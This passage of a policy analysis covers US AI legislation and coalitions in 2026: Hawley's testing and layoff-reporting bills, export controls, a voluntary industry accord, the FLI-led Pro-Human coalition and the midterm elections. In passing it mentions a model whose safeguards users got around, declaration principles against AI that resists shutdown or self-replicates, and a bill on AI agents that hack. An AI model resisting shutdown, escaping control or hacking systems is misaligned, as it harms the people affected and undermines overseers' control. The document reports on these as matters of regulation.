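The government also used compulsory powers. About two weeks after the order, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, following a report that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no way to block only foreign users in real time, so it removed public access to both models worldwide. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30.

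Warner and four other Senate Democrats called this approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked the administration to work with Congress on a law. The Anthropic case is a good argument for one, because it suggests that companies may face sudden restrictions even without a testing law. The Risk Evaluation Act would give them a regular testing program, but the government could still use export controls.

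On September 29, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump signed a one-page accord with Amodei, Huang, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
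- hire an independent external auditor;
- have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's commitment to monitor models during training applies earlier than the Risk Evaluation Act's ban on release. But the accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they must use, and it contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Krishnan, Blumenthal replied at the rogue AI hearing that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

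*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord's commitments could become law "over time". Legislators could use the accord as a starting point, but in the short term it helped Johnson argue that the industry was already acting.

### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and took the Senate 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers at least a major factor in how they chose a candidate for Congress, Crowell & Moring reported. The question combined the two, so it is unclear how many of these voters cared about testing frontier models rather than electricity bills.

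Sanders is expected to become chairman of the HELP Committee, according to WFTV. He could then schedule a hearing and markup for a new version of the Job Impacts Act. Since he also wants layoff reports, the bill should have a much better chance in committee than it did under Cassidy. But he may prefer to spend the committee's time on shorter working hours, worker ownership or his other proposals.

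Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. She published her own framework on October 7. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, write safety standards. Independent auditors would check that developers met them before release, and companies would have to report serious incidents. The framework also calls for protections for workers and human oversight of AI in employment decisions, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

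She is therefore more likely than Cruz to support compulsory testing, but not necessarily through the Energy Department. A new Commerce Committee bill might include Hawley and Blumenthal's main idea without using their text. In the House, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act after the election so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so the bill could lose its Republican partner.

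Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as their leader on December 1, will have the most control over floor votes from January. His spokeswoman promised comprehensive legislation on AI's risks to national security, workers and consumers. But Democrats had not agreed whether to create a special AI committee, and some House members who expected to lead existing committees were trying to protect their authority.

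Schumer's record is another reason for caution. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write that several bipartisan AI bills failed when he was last majority leader. They partly blame the nine closed-door forums he organized, because the public learned little about the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

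### What would the bills need in 2027?

According to AP, Congress had not agreed on the main elements of an AI law by December 4, so both bills will very likely lapse on January 3. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

If every Senate Democrat supported a new version, it would need four Republicans, presumably including Hawley, to reach the 60 votes that can end debate. House Democrats could pass it without Republican votes if they stayed mostly united.

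Trump would then have to sign the bill or let it become law without his signature. If he vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. For that, the sponsors would need at least 11 Senate Republicans and, based on the 259 seats Democrats have won, 31 House Republicans.

Many Republicans might accept layoff reports before they accepted compulsory AI testing, but there is no evidence so far that either bill can attract them. The sponsors could instead try to persuade Trump that the Risk Evaluation Act would give his own voluntary testing a firmer basis, as Hawley has suggested. This argument would be easier to make for a narrow bill on national security tests than for one that also covers nationalizing AI.

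The sponsors could also attach their language to a spending bill or the annual defense bill. Trump would then have to veto the entire measure to stop it, which would be harder for him than rejecting an AI bill alone. Negotiators from both parties would still have to accept the language, and they would have to weigh AI testing against other priorities, such as limits on chip exports.

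## Did unions, populist conservatives and AI safety groups work together outside the Senate?

In 2026, unions, populist conservatives and AI safety groups signed some of the same public statements and spoke at the same events. They agreed on principles more easily than on legislation, and no union is known to have formally endorsed the Risk Evaluation Act or the Job Impacts Act.

Most of this cooperation went through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on the risks of powerful technologies since 2014. It is best known for a 2023 open letter asking AI labs to pause their most advanced training for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.

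### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, FLI held the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day, invitation-only event at a Washington hotel. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other. The union speakers were Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions; Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers; and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) also lists Richard Blumenthal, Greg Casar, Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy. Blumenthal and Blackburn were sponsors of the Risk Evaluation Act by then, but news accounts do not list Hawley or Warner as speakers.

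Nearly 300 people heard Sanders in the ballroom, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute put attendance at more than 650, a figure that may include people who came for other parts of the day.

Press reports name FLI as the organizer and mention no outside sponsor. FLI could easily afford the event. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin gave it about $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to the World Socialist Web Site.

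Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and that a system smarter than people could escape human control. He asked President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping, whom Trump was due to meet the following week. Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that the treaty would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders also challenged AI executives to stop funding political groups that target candidates who want strong AI rules.

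Bannon praised Sanders's summary of the risks and then made a nationalist case for controlling AI. He wanted to stop American chips, technology and knowledge from reaching China, and to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. He also accused AI executives of wanting the public to bear the risks, including the cost of any bailouts, while they kept the profits. Sanders similarly complained that a handful of the world's richest people had made virtually all the decisions about AI.

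Sanders used his speech to promote the superintelligence ban that he and Casar were about to introduce. News reports do not describe the Assembly as a whole endorsing any bill, including that one and Hawley's two.

The organizers announced some joint projects, including a "freeze AI" campaign, with a national walkout planned for October 20, and the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes the coalition as spanning technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building, but does not list labor. The coalition's projects include coordinating state, federal and international policy and designing safer AI systems. Its steering committee has five organizations, including FLI and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor. None of the five is a union, although union leaders had a prominent place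 on stage at the Assembly, which gave rise to the coalition.

### Congress or the president?

Sanders wanted Congress to act, but Bannon thought legislation would take too long because the technology and its dangers were so complicated. He told the audience, "This is going to have to be executive action." He had endorsed Blackburn's draft bill nine months earlier, so he was not against legislation in principle.

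Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, thought Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation that year. Bannon's faster alternative, an executive order, depended on Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax" the day before. Even if Trump had issued one, a later president could have reversed it much more easily than a law.

Sanders and Bannon also disagreed about China. Sanders's treaty would need Beijing's agreement, while Bannon wanted to cut China off before turning to AI regulation at home. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) presented this disagreement as evidence of the new alliance's limits.

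Sanders and Bannon were closer on chips than their speeches suggested, because Sanders's data center moratorium bill would probably stop AI chip exports to China too. But Sanders would lift the ban if China adopted comparable laws, whereas Bannon wanted China to have no access to American AI technology.

### Joint statements

Members of the different camps had already signed several statements together. These three had the clearest demands:

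| Statement | Notable supporters | On labor | On safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | AI researchers, FLI, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck | Warns of "economic obsolescence" but has no labor demand | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Three labor organizations, several AI safety groups, Bannon, Beck and the conservative Institute for Family Studies | Share AI's benefits broadly; require democratic support for decisions on how AI transforms work | The same condition on superintelligence, plus off-switches and independent review before development |
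| Letter on workers and AI, spring 2026 | The AFL-CIO and other large unions, FLI and two other AI policy groups | Make workers' rights and livelihoods the core of federal AI law | Let states go further than federal rules |

Besides Bannon and Beck, the signers of the 30-word superintelligence statement included Prince Harry, former national security adviser Susan Rice and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* interpreted the conservative names as an attempt by FLI to appeal to Trump's supporters.

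The Declaration took more negotiation. In January 2026, FLI brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives, according to Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a repost of a Verge article. FLI deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's *War Room* and co-founder of the group Humans First, was surprised by the range of people there and said they quickly agreed on the main safety concerns, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*.

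Hardin (2026) says in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) own announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, that the participants wrote the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. FLI had a large influence on the wording. *Keep The Future Human* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), its meeting page, credits FLI with writing the preamble, and the published preamble opens with the same words.

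That may help explain why the safety demands are much more specific than the labor demands. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles. The signers wanted to forbid AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist shutdown. They also wanted criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm. Only one principle mentions work, and another is that AI's prosperity should be "shared broadly". Neither would require an employer to report a layoff, retrain anyone or bargain with a union.

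Broad wording also made it easier for the Institute for Family Studies and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute to sign the same document. A principle endorsing the PRO Act, for example, would probably have kept conservatives who support right-to-work laws from signing. But the broad wording left open most of the questions a labor bill would have to answer.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, led a letter to Congress on workers and AI with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. Its signers included the Communications Workers of America, the Service Employees International Union, the United Food and Commercial Workers and two AI policy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode. The signers warned that AI in the workplace could lead to discrimination, invade workers' privacy and weaken their rights. The Future of Life Institute added its name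 after the letter had gone to Congress, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

FLI's signature shows that the support went both ways. Labor organizations had endorsed a ban on superintelligence in March, and by May 7 FLI, the country's most prominent safety group, had endorsed labor's priorities. But neither Humans First, the Institute for Family Studies nor any other prominent group from the populist right signed the letter. The letter also attacked Trump's order against state AI laws as a favor to "tech oligarchs", which would have made it hard for his allies to sign.

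### Opposition to overriding state laws

The camps came closest to agreeing on legislation when they opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws. In 2025, the progressive group Demand Progress led more than 140 organizations against a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. Demand Progress (2025) reports that Encode helped it track senators' votes. Blackburn, a conservative, helped defeat the ban in the Senate.

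A similar mix of people, including Weingarten, Roy and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the preemption in the Great American AI Act, the bipartisan House draft. In June, SEIU joined more than 130 groups in asking congressional leaders to reject it, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*.

Opposition of this kind requires less agreement than writing a law. Roy could object because he wanted to protect the powers of the states, and unions because they wanted to keep particular state protections for workers. They all wanted Congress not to act. To pass the Job Impacts Act, they would have to agree on who must report layoffs, and probably on what happens to a company that doesn't.

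### Who endorsed Hawley's bills?

| Group | Risk Evaluation Act | Job Impacts Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | No formal endorsement found | No formal endorsement found |
| AI safety and policy groups | Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it; MIRI commented favorably | No formal endorsement of the separate bill found |

None of the joint statements clearly endorses either bill, though a union may have backed one in a letter or meeting that got little attention. The Declaration does not name a bill. In the letter on workers and AI, the signers praised legislation on "improvements to labor market data", which could describe the Job Impacts Act but fits the AI Workforce PREPARE Act at least as well.

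The four AI policy groups that backed Blackburn's draft probably had no strong objection to its layoff reports. But their support doesn't show that they would have campaigned for the Job Impacts Act, since the draft also included frontier testing, which they cared about more.

The lack of union support is more surprising. Unions want companies to disclose AI layoffs, as their campaign for New York's reporting bill showed. But that bill had already passed the legislature, while the Job Impacts Act was stuck in committee, so unions may have put their effort where it was more likely to help.

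Unions also had their own agenda. The AFL-CIO's Workers First Initiative on AI aims to give workers a voice in AI policy and create good union jobs. Neither Hawley bill would do much toward those goals. The Teamsters, who had Hawley speak at their convention in June, signed neither the Declaration nor the letter on workers and AI.

### The case for a real alliance

FLI and its allies have met repeatedly over almost a year, and some have taken on new commitments. Bannon signed the superintelligence statement, then the Declaration, then spoke at the Assembly. Weingarten signed the Declaration and helped oppose the House draft before also speaking at the Assembly. Both could have stopped after one signature if they had wanted only a little publicity.

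FLI has also hired a labor outreach lead, Wes McEnany, to maintain its relations with unions. According to the Future of Life Institute's page *Wes McEnany*, he was previously deputy labor policy director for the Senate HELP Committee, where he worked on job losses from AI. He would therefore know the subject and many of the people handling the Job Impacts Act.

The allies also share an opponent. An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, noted that both Sanders and Bannon had attacked the corporate "oligarchs" behind AI. It argued that AI had become the best example of an economy that many Americans think is rigged for the rich. The essay also said that more than 60 percent of Americans, including 60 percent of Trump supporters, believed AI could destroy humanity. If those figures are right, a politician from either party could talk about jobs and safety without first persuading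 most voters that there is a problem.

FLI's own polling suggests that its proposals are popular too. In a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69 percent wanted a ban on superintelligence until developers could prove it safe. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) shows that respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, so the results depend partly on how FLI worded them. A survey answer also doesn't show how much someone cares about an issue, or whether they would vote for a candidate from the other party because of it.

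### Objections within each camp

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the far left. Joseph Kishore, writing for the World Socialist Web Site, accused Sanders and the union leaders of giving political legitimacy to fascists. He pointed to Bannon and to Amy Kremer of Humans First, whose earlier organization, Women for America First, organized the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. He also objected to Blackburn, who had pledged to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships". He thought an alliance with them would weaken opposition to Trump, and he found it absurd for speakers to denounce oligarchs at an event run by a billionaire-funded organization.

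Kishore's site is hostile to union leaders in general, so his article is poor evidence of what their members think. But his objection about legitimacy is serious. A teacher or a hotel worker may fear deportations more than superintelligence, and could reasonably ask what the union gained by sharing a stage with people who support deportations. So far, it has gained publicity and a set of broad principles. Defenders can reply that Sanders conceded nothing to Bannon and criticized Trump from the same stage, calling his ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing".

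Some people on the right share Sanders's fears but distrust his remedies. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative columnist wrote that Sanders's warnings about lost jobs and the power of technology companies sounded like something he could have written. But he suspected they would "quickly diverge on the solutions". He was reluctant to call for new regulation because he thought sweeping government interventions usually did more harm than good.

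Conservatives have been less open about their distrust of unions, but it appears in how they have organized. American Compass, the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and other conservative groups sit on the policy council of the Alliance for a Better Future. This coalition campaigns for AI safeguards for children and workers, and expected to spend at least eight figures in 2026. Fox News' *AI risks to kids, workers rising faster than regulation, new group warns* names no union on the council. Similarly, Hawley speaks for workers and wants to regulate their employers, but he opposed the PRO Act.

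Safety advocates have had their own complaints. In February 2026 the safety group Pause AI protested in Britain with the left-leaning group Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who attended and believes AI could wipe out humanity, wrote that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb", according to Understanding AI. He felt the event was mainly a general left-wing protest against large technology companies, and that Pull the Plug was not really cooperating with his group.

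The two sides have also supported rival candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by Carson supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. But in June, Foushee worked with Casar, Sanders's partner on the superintelligence ban, to introduce a bill to study AI's effects on workers.

A deeper disagreement is over whether to believe the warnings of extinction at all. According to Understanding AI, some opponents of the industry dismiss them as industry hype. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. Talk of a future catastrophe can also distract from people who are losing work now, and a labor advocate might worry that Congress will respond to the risk of catastrophe and neglect the job losses.

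This suspicion of a sales campaign doesn't fit the safety groups very well, because many of them want to stop companies from building their most ambitious products. The teachers' and actors' unions signed the Declaration's demand for a ban on superintelligence, so at least some labor leaders take the danger seriously, or think they lose nothing by saying so. But the worry about priorities is reasonable, because the Declaration has detailed rules for AI systems and almost none for employers.

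## Did the Senate partnerships last and grow?

A durable coalition keeps working together, gains members, agrees on remedies and stays together even when its members have to give something up. By December 2026, Hawley was still working with both Blumenthal and Warner. But few other senators had joined the two bills, the partners had moved toward different remedies, and they had rarely had to give anything up to stay together.

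One joint bill is weak evidence of an alliance, because two senators can introduce a bill mostly for publicity. An alliance needs new members because ending debate takes 60 votes, and its members need to agree on a remedy because a shared concern is not enough to write a law. If working together has never put the partners at a disadvantage, they may also stop as soon as it does.

### Repeated joint action

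Hawley was an original sponsor of at least six AI bills with Democrats between July 2025 and October 2026:

| Date | Bill | Original partners | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Blumenthal | Personal data and copyrighted works used in training |
| September 29, 2025 | AI LEAD Act | Durbin | Lawsuits over harm from AI products |
| September 29, 2025 | Risk Evaluation Act | Blumenthal | Federal testing of frontier AI |
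| October 2025 | GUARD Act | Blumenthal, Murphy, Warner and Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican | Children's use of chatbots |
| November 5, 2025 | Job Impacts Act | Warner | AI layoffs |
| October 1, 2026 | AI Agent Accountability Act | Murphy | Hacking by AI agents |

Hawley's partnership with Blumenthal has the longest record. It began with their 2023 framework, and they were still asking for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act in September 2026. Blumenthal urged support for the bill again at Hawley's hearing on rogue AI later that month, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

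Hawley and Warner worked together less often on jobs. After introducing the Job Impacts Act, they organized the March 2026 letter to the statistical agencies, but Warner found other Republican partners for his next two bills on AI and work. He and Hawley remained partners on the GUARD Act. When the Judiciary Committee approved it in April, *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026), from Warner's office, listed Hawley, Blumenthal, Murphy and Britt as his fellow sponsors.

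### How many senators joined?

The two bills each started with a single cosponsor and gained very few afterward:

| Bill | Cosponsors at introduction | Later counts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | 1 | 2 in mid-March 2026; still 2 on June 22 |
| Job Impacts Act | 1 | 2 on March 20, 2026; 3 by May |
| GUARD Act | 4 | 11 on December 10, 2025; 17 around April 30, 2026 |

Marsha Blackburn became the Risk Evaluation Act's second cosponsor in the week before March 21, according to Chemical Facility Security News. Three months later, LegisLetter still listed only her and Blumenthal as cosponsors. A March 20 U.S. Congress listing for the Job Impacts Act showed two Democratic cosponsors, who must have been Warner and Tim Kaine, and no Republican ones. By May, the tracker PolicyRisk showed that Blackburn had joined that bill too.

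Blackburn was the only senator to join the Risk Evaluation Act in almost nine months. In the same week that she joined, she published her own draft, which included both of Hawley's programs. Her support is therefore real, but she may have signed because she was already using the text rather than because Hawley and Blumenthal had built a wider alliance.

Political scientists disagree about how much cosponsorship matters. Daniel Kessler and Keith Krehbiel, in *Dynamics of Cosponsorship* (1996), argued that members of Congress use it mainly to signal to each other rather than to voters. If they are right, other senators will take a list of two or three names as a sign that few colleagues have studied the bill and liked it.

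More recently, Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman found in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (2023) that members who attract a larger share of their cosponsors from the other party tend to be more successful lawmakers. Hawley does well on this measure. Democrats were one of the Risk Evaluation Act's two cosponsors, two of the Job Impacts Act's three, and seven of the GUARD Act's first eleven. His two smaller bills had a good balance between the parties, then, but very few supporters from either. (With only two or three names, the share also changes a lot whenever anyone signs.)

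### Why did the GUARD Act attract more senators?

Seven senators had joined the GUARD Act's four original cosponsors by December 10, 2025. They were three Republicans (Tom Cotton, James Lankford and Mike Lee) and four Democrats (Ruben Gallego, Maggie Hassan, Mark Kelly and Peter Welch), according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. The law firm Covington counted seventeen cosponsors when the bill left committee in April 2026.

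The GUARD Act would ban a product for minors and create new crimes for AI companies, while the Job Impacts Act would only require employers to report job numbers. Support for the GUARD Act from the conservatives Cotton, Lankford and Lee suggests that Republicans will regulate AI companies quite strictly where children are concerned. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley said that the committee's 22 members approved the bill despite a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry".

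Other bills about children have also won broad support. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn and Blumenthal sponsor, had 75 Senate cosponsors by August 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). On the same day, the Commerce Committee unanimously approved a bill on parental controls for chatbots by Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat.

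The Cruz-Schatz bill's supporters are a better example of an alliance between labor, the populist right and AI safety groups than the supporters of Hawley's two bills. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists among them the American Federation of Teachers; the Bull Moose Project, American Principles Project and Citizens for Renewing America on the right; and the AI safety groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI. But the teachers' union is an unusual case because its members work with children, so its support is weak evidence of how truckers' or grocery workers' unions would respond.

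The Job Impacts Act's small number of cosponsors doesn't show that labor is an unpopular subject. The Risk Evaluation Act barely deals with labor, and it had even fewer cosponsors. Support for better data on AI and jobs was also spread over four Senate bills and the March letter. At least 13 senators, eight of them Republicans, sponsored one of the bills or signed the letter, compared with the 12 sponsors, including Hawley, that the GUARD Act had in December.

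But of the seven other senators who signed the March letter with Hawley and Warner, only Kaine had cosponsored the pair's Job Impacts Act by May. Hassan and Kelly had signed the letter and cosponsored Hawley's GUARD Act, so they were interested in AI's effects on work and willing to work with him. They either had doubts about requiring employers to report, preferred another bill (as Hassan did), or never got around to signing on.

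Hawley could also use personal accounts to promote the GUARD Act. At a press conference he held in October 2025, parents described what chatbots had told their children. It is harder to find someone who can describe what a quarterly layoff report would have prevented, or what a federal test of an unreleased model would have found.

Cosponsors do not guarantee that a bill becomes law either. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. In 2026 the House passed a version that Blackburn called "toothless", and the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

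### Did the partners agree on remedies?

In 2025 Hawley, Blumenthal and Warner agreed that Congress should first collect information from tests of AI models and from employers. A year later, each was focusing mostly on something different.

Hawley turned to liability. The day after the rogue AI hearing, he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The bill would extend the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to cases in which an AI agent does the hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two kinds of liability:

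- Someone who knowingly runs an agent could be liable if it recklessly causes hacking damage.
- A developer could be liable, in civil and criminal court, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time".

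The Risk Evaluation Act's testing is meant to find a dangerous ability before the public gets the model, while this bill would give companies a reason to prevent harm by making them liable for it afterward. The two could work well together. If the Energy Department had told a developer that its agent could break into hospital networks, the developer could hardly argue later that it had no reason to know. But some test results would be classified, which could make them hard to use in court, and MeriTalk's account of the new bill does not mention the testing program.

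The Hawley-Murphy bill would cover some of the harm that the testing bill would miss, because it would apply to an agent's actions whether or not the company has released the agent. Like the AI LEAD Act, it would probably not help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

Warner moved toward enforceable standards. He introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 with fellow Democrats Schatz and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. In July, he had proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund to pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their workers. Crowell & Moring said the money would come from revenue connected with the depreciation of AI data centers. Hawley had offered no comparable plan to pay for retraining.

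Blumenthal stayed closest to the original bill. These positions are compatible, and a future law could combine testing, standards, liability and retraining. But by the fall of 2026 the senators had not written one together, and the partners held three different positions.

### One coalition or several pairs?

The partnerships look mostly like separate pairings between Hawley and individual Democrats. Apart from the GUARD Act, each of the six bills in the table pairs him with one Democrat (Blumenthal, Durbin, Murphy or Warner), so none of those five bills links two Democrats.

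Hawley's two main bills probably did not belong to one coalition. In the sponsor lists from May and June 2026, five senators had sponsored at least one of the bills, but only Hawley and Blackburn had sponsored both. Warner had not joined the testing bill, nor had Blumenthal joined the layoff bill.

Working in pairs lets each Democrat choose a subject he cares about, and a failed partnership on one bill does not damage the rest. But the arrangement depends on Hawley. If he lost interest or ran for another office, the Democrats would have to find new Republican partners for most of these bills.

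Hawley, Blumenthal, Warner and Murphy formed a larger group on the GUARD Act, so child safety is the one AI subject where they acted somewhat like a coalition.

Republicans other than Hawley also worked with Democrats on AI. In September 2026, talks among Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were the most likely route to an AI law that year, despite disagreements over how far to go, according to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. In the House, Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by November. Obernolte and his cosponsors made up just under 3 percent of the House, about the same share as the Risk Evaluation Act's three sponsors in the 100-member Senate.

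### The 99-to-1 vote

The largest show of agreement on AI in this Congress came before Hawley introduced either bill. In the summer of 2025, Republicans were passing a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. On June 30, Blackburn submitted an amendment to delete the moratorium, and the Senate approved it 99 to 1 the next day, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*. Maria Cantwell cosponsored the amendment.

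Blackburn had first tried to negotiate a compromise with Cruz, who had championed the moratorium. She told MeriTalk that she gave up because the new wording could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (*Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*). A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked Congress to drop the measure. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online had also asked Congress to drop it (PBS, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

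Hawley, Blumenthal, Warner and Bernie Sanders were among the 99 senators who voted to delete the moratorium, but so was Cruz. Only Thom Tillis voted to keep it. Cruz presumably voted to delete it because he could see that he had lost, and he later supported overriding some state laws. The 99 senators rejected the moratorium that night, but they did not all want the same rules.

Blocking a measure is much easier than agreeing on one. For example, three senators might vote together to delete the moratorium even though one wants to leave AI to the states, another wants strict federal testing, and the third wants light national rules but thinks this moratorium is badly written. But if each senator's preferred law seemed worse to the other two than no new law, they could not pass anything.

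The Senate's rules add to the difference, because an amendment to a budget bill can pass with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Republicans also gave up little by deleting the moratorium, because they kept everything else in the bill. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reports that the Senate passed the rest 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, and that Trump signed it on July 4.

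### The later fights over state laws

The agreement became much smaller when opposing preemption meant opposing the president. In March 2026 Schatz introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal Trump's order against state AI laws, an order that relied partly on withholding federal money. All six original sponsors, including Murphy and Kim, were Democrats, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). Some Republicans may have disliked the order but not wanted to sign a Democratic bill against it.

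Republicans remained divided over state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported broad limits on them, and Representative Kat Cammack of Florida said companies could not survive 50 different sets of rules. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, countered that Republican states such as Texas, Florida and Utah had been leading the effort to hold technology companies accountable while Congress did nothing, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

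Outside groups agreed on the outline of a law as well as on what they opposed. The Institute for Family Studies and the progressive groups Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action all signed the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders that Americans for Responsible Innovation published. They agreed on binding federal standards that states could exceed, but not on which agency would run the law or what the standards would be.

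On December 1, 2026, panelists at a conference in Washington were still debating whether federal law should override state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected to the FRONTIER Act's three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks while states kept control of fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade association, wanted a consistent national approach.

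Fiefia's division of the work is a plausible compromise, and it would suit the Risk Evaluation Act, which deals mostly with catastrophic risks. But it would still override some state safety laws, and it does not settle which level of government should regulate layoffs.

### Did anyone pay a price?

The partnerships were politically harder for Hawley than for his partners. His request for a vote became public the day after Trump called fears about AI a hoax, and he held his hearing the day after Trump signed the voluntary accord. Roll Call described his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House.

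He got little support from the Republicans on his subcommittee. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa emphasized competition with China. Ashley Moody of Florida was somewhat closer to his position, asking witnesses about transparency and incident reports.

Blumenthal and Warner had less to lose within their party, since most Senate Democrats wanted mandatory rules, but they risked helping a Republican rival look like a defender of workers. Robert Kuttner discussed this worry in *The Post-Trump Republican to Watch (and Watch Out For)* (2026), an article about Hawley as a possible future leader of his party. Lindsay Owens, head of the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative, told him that Democrats "may be outflanked" on corporate power. Murphy still introduced a bill with Hawley three weeks later.

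But neither bill came to a vote, so the partners never had to decide what they would give up to pass it. Cruz, for example, could have offered to move the Risk Evaluation Act through his committee if it also overrode state safety laws. Hawley might have accepted to get mandatory testing, while Blumenthal might have refused in order to keep the state laws. Their partnership has survived criticism and delay, but it hasn't yet faced a choice like that.

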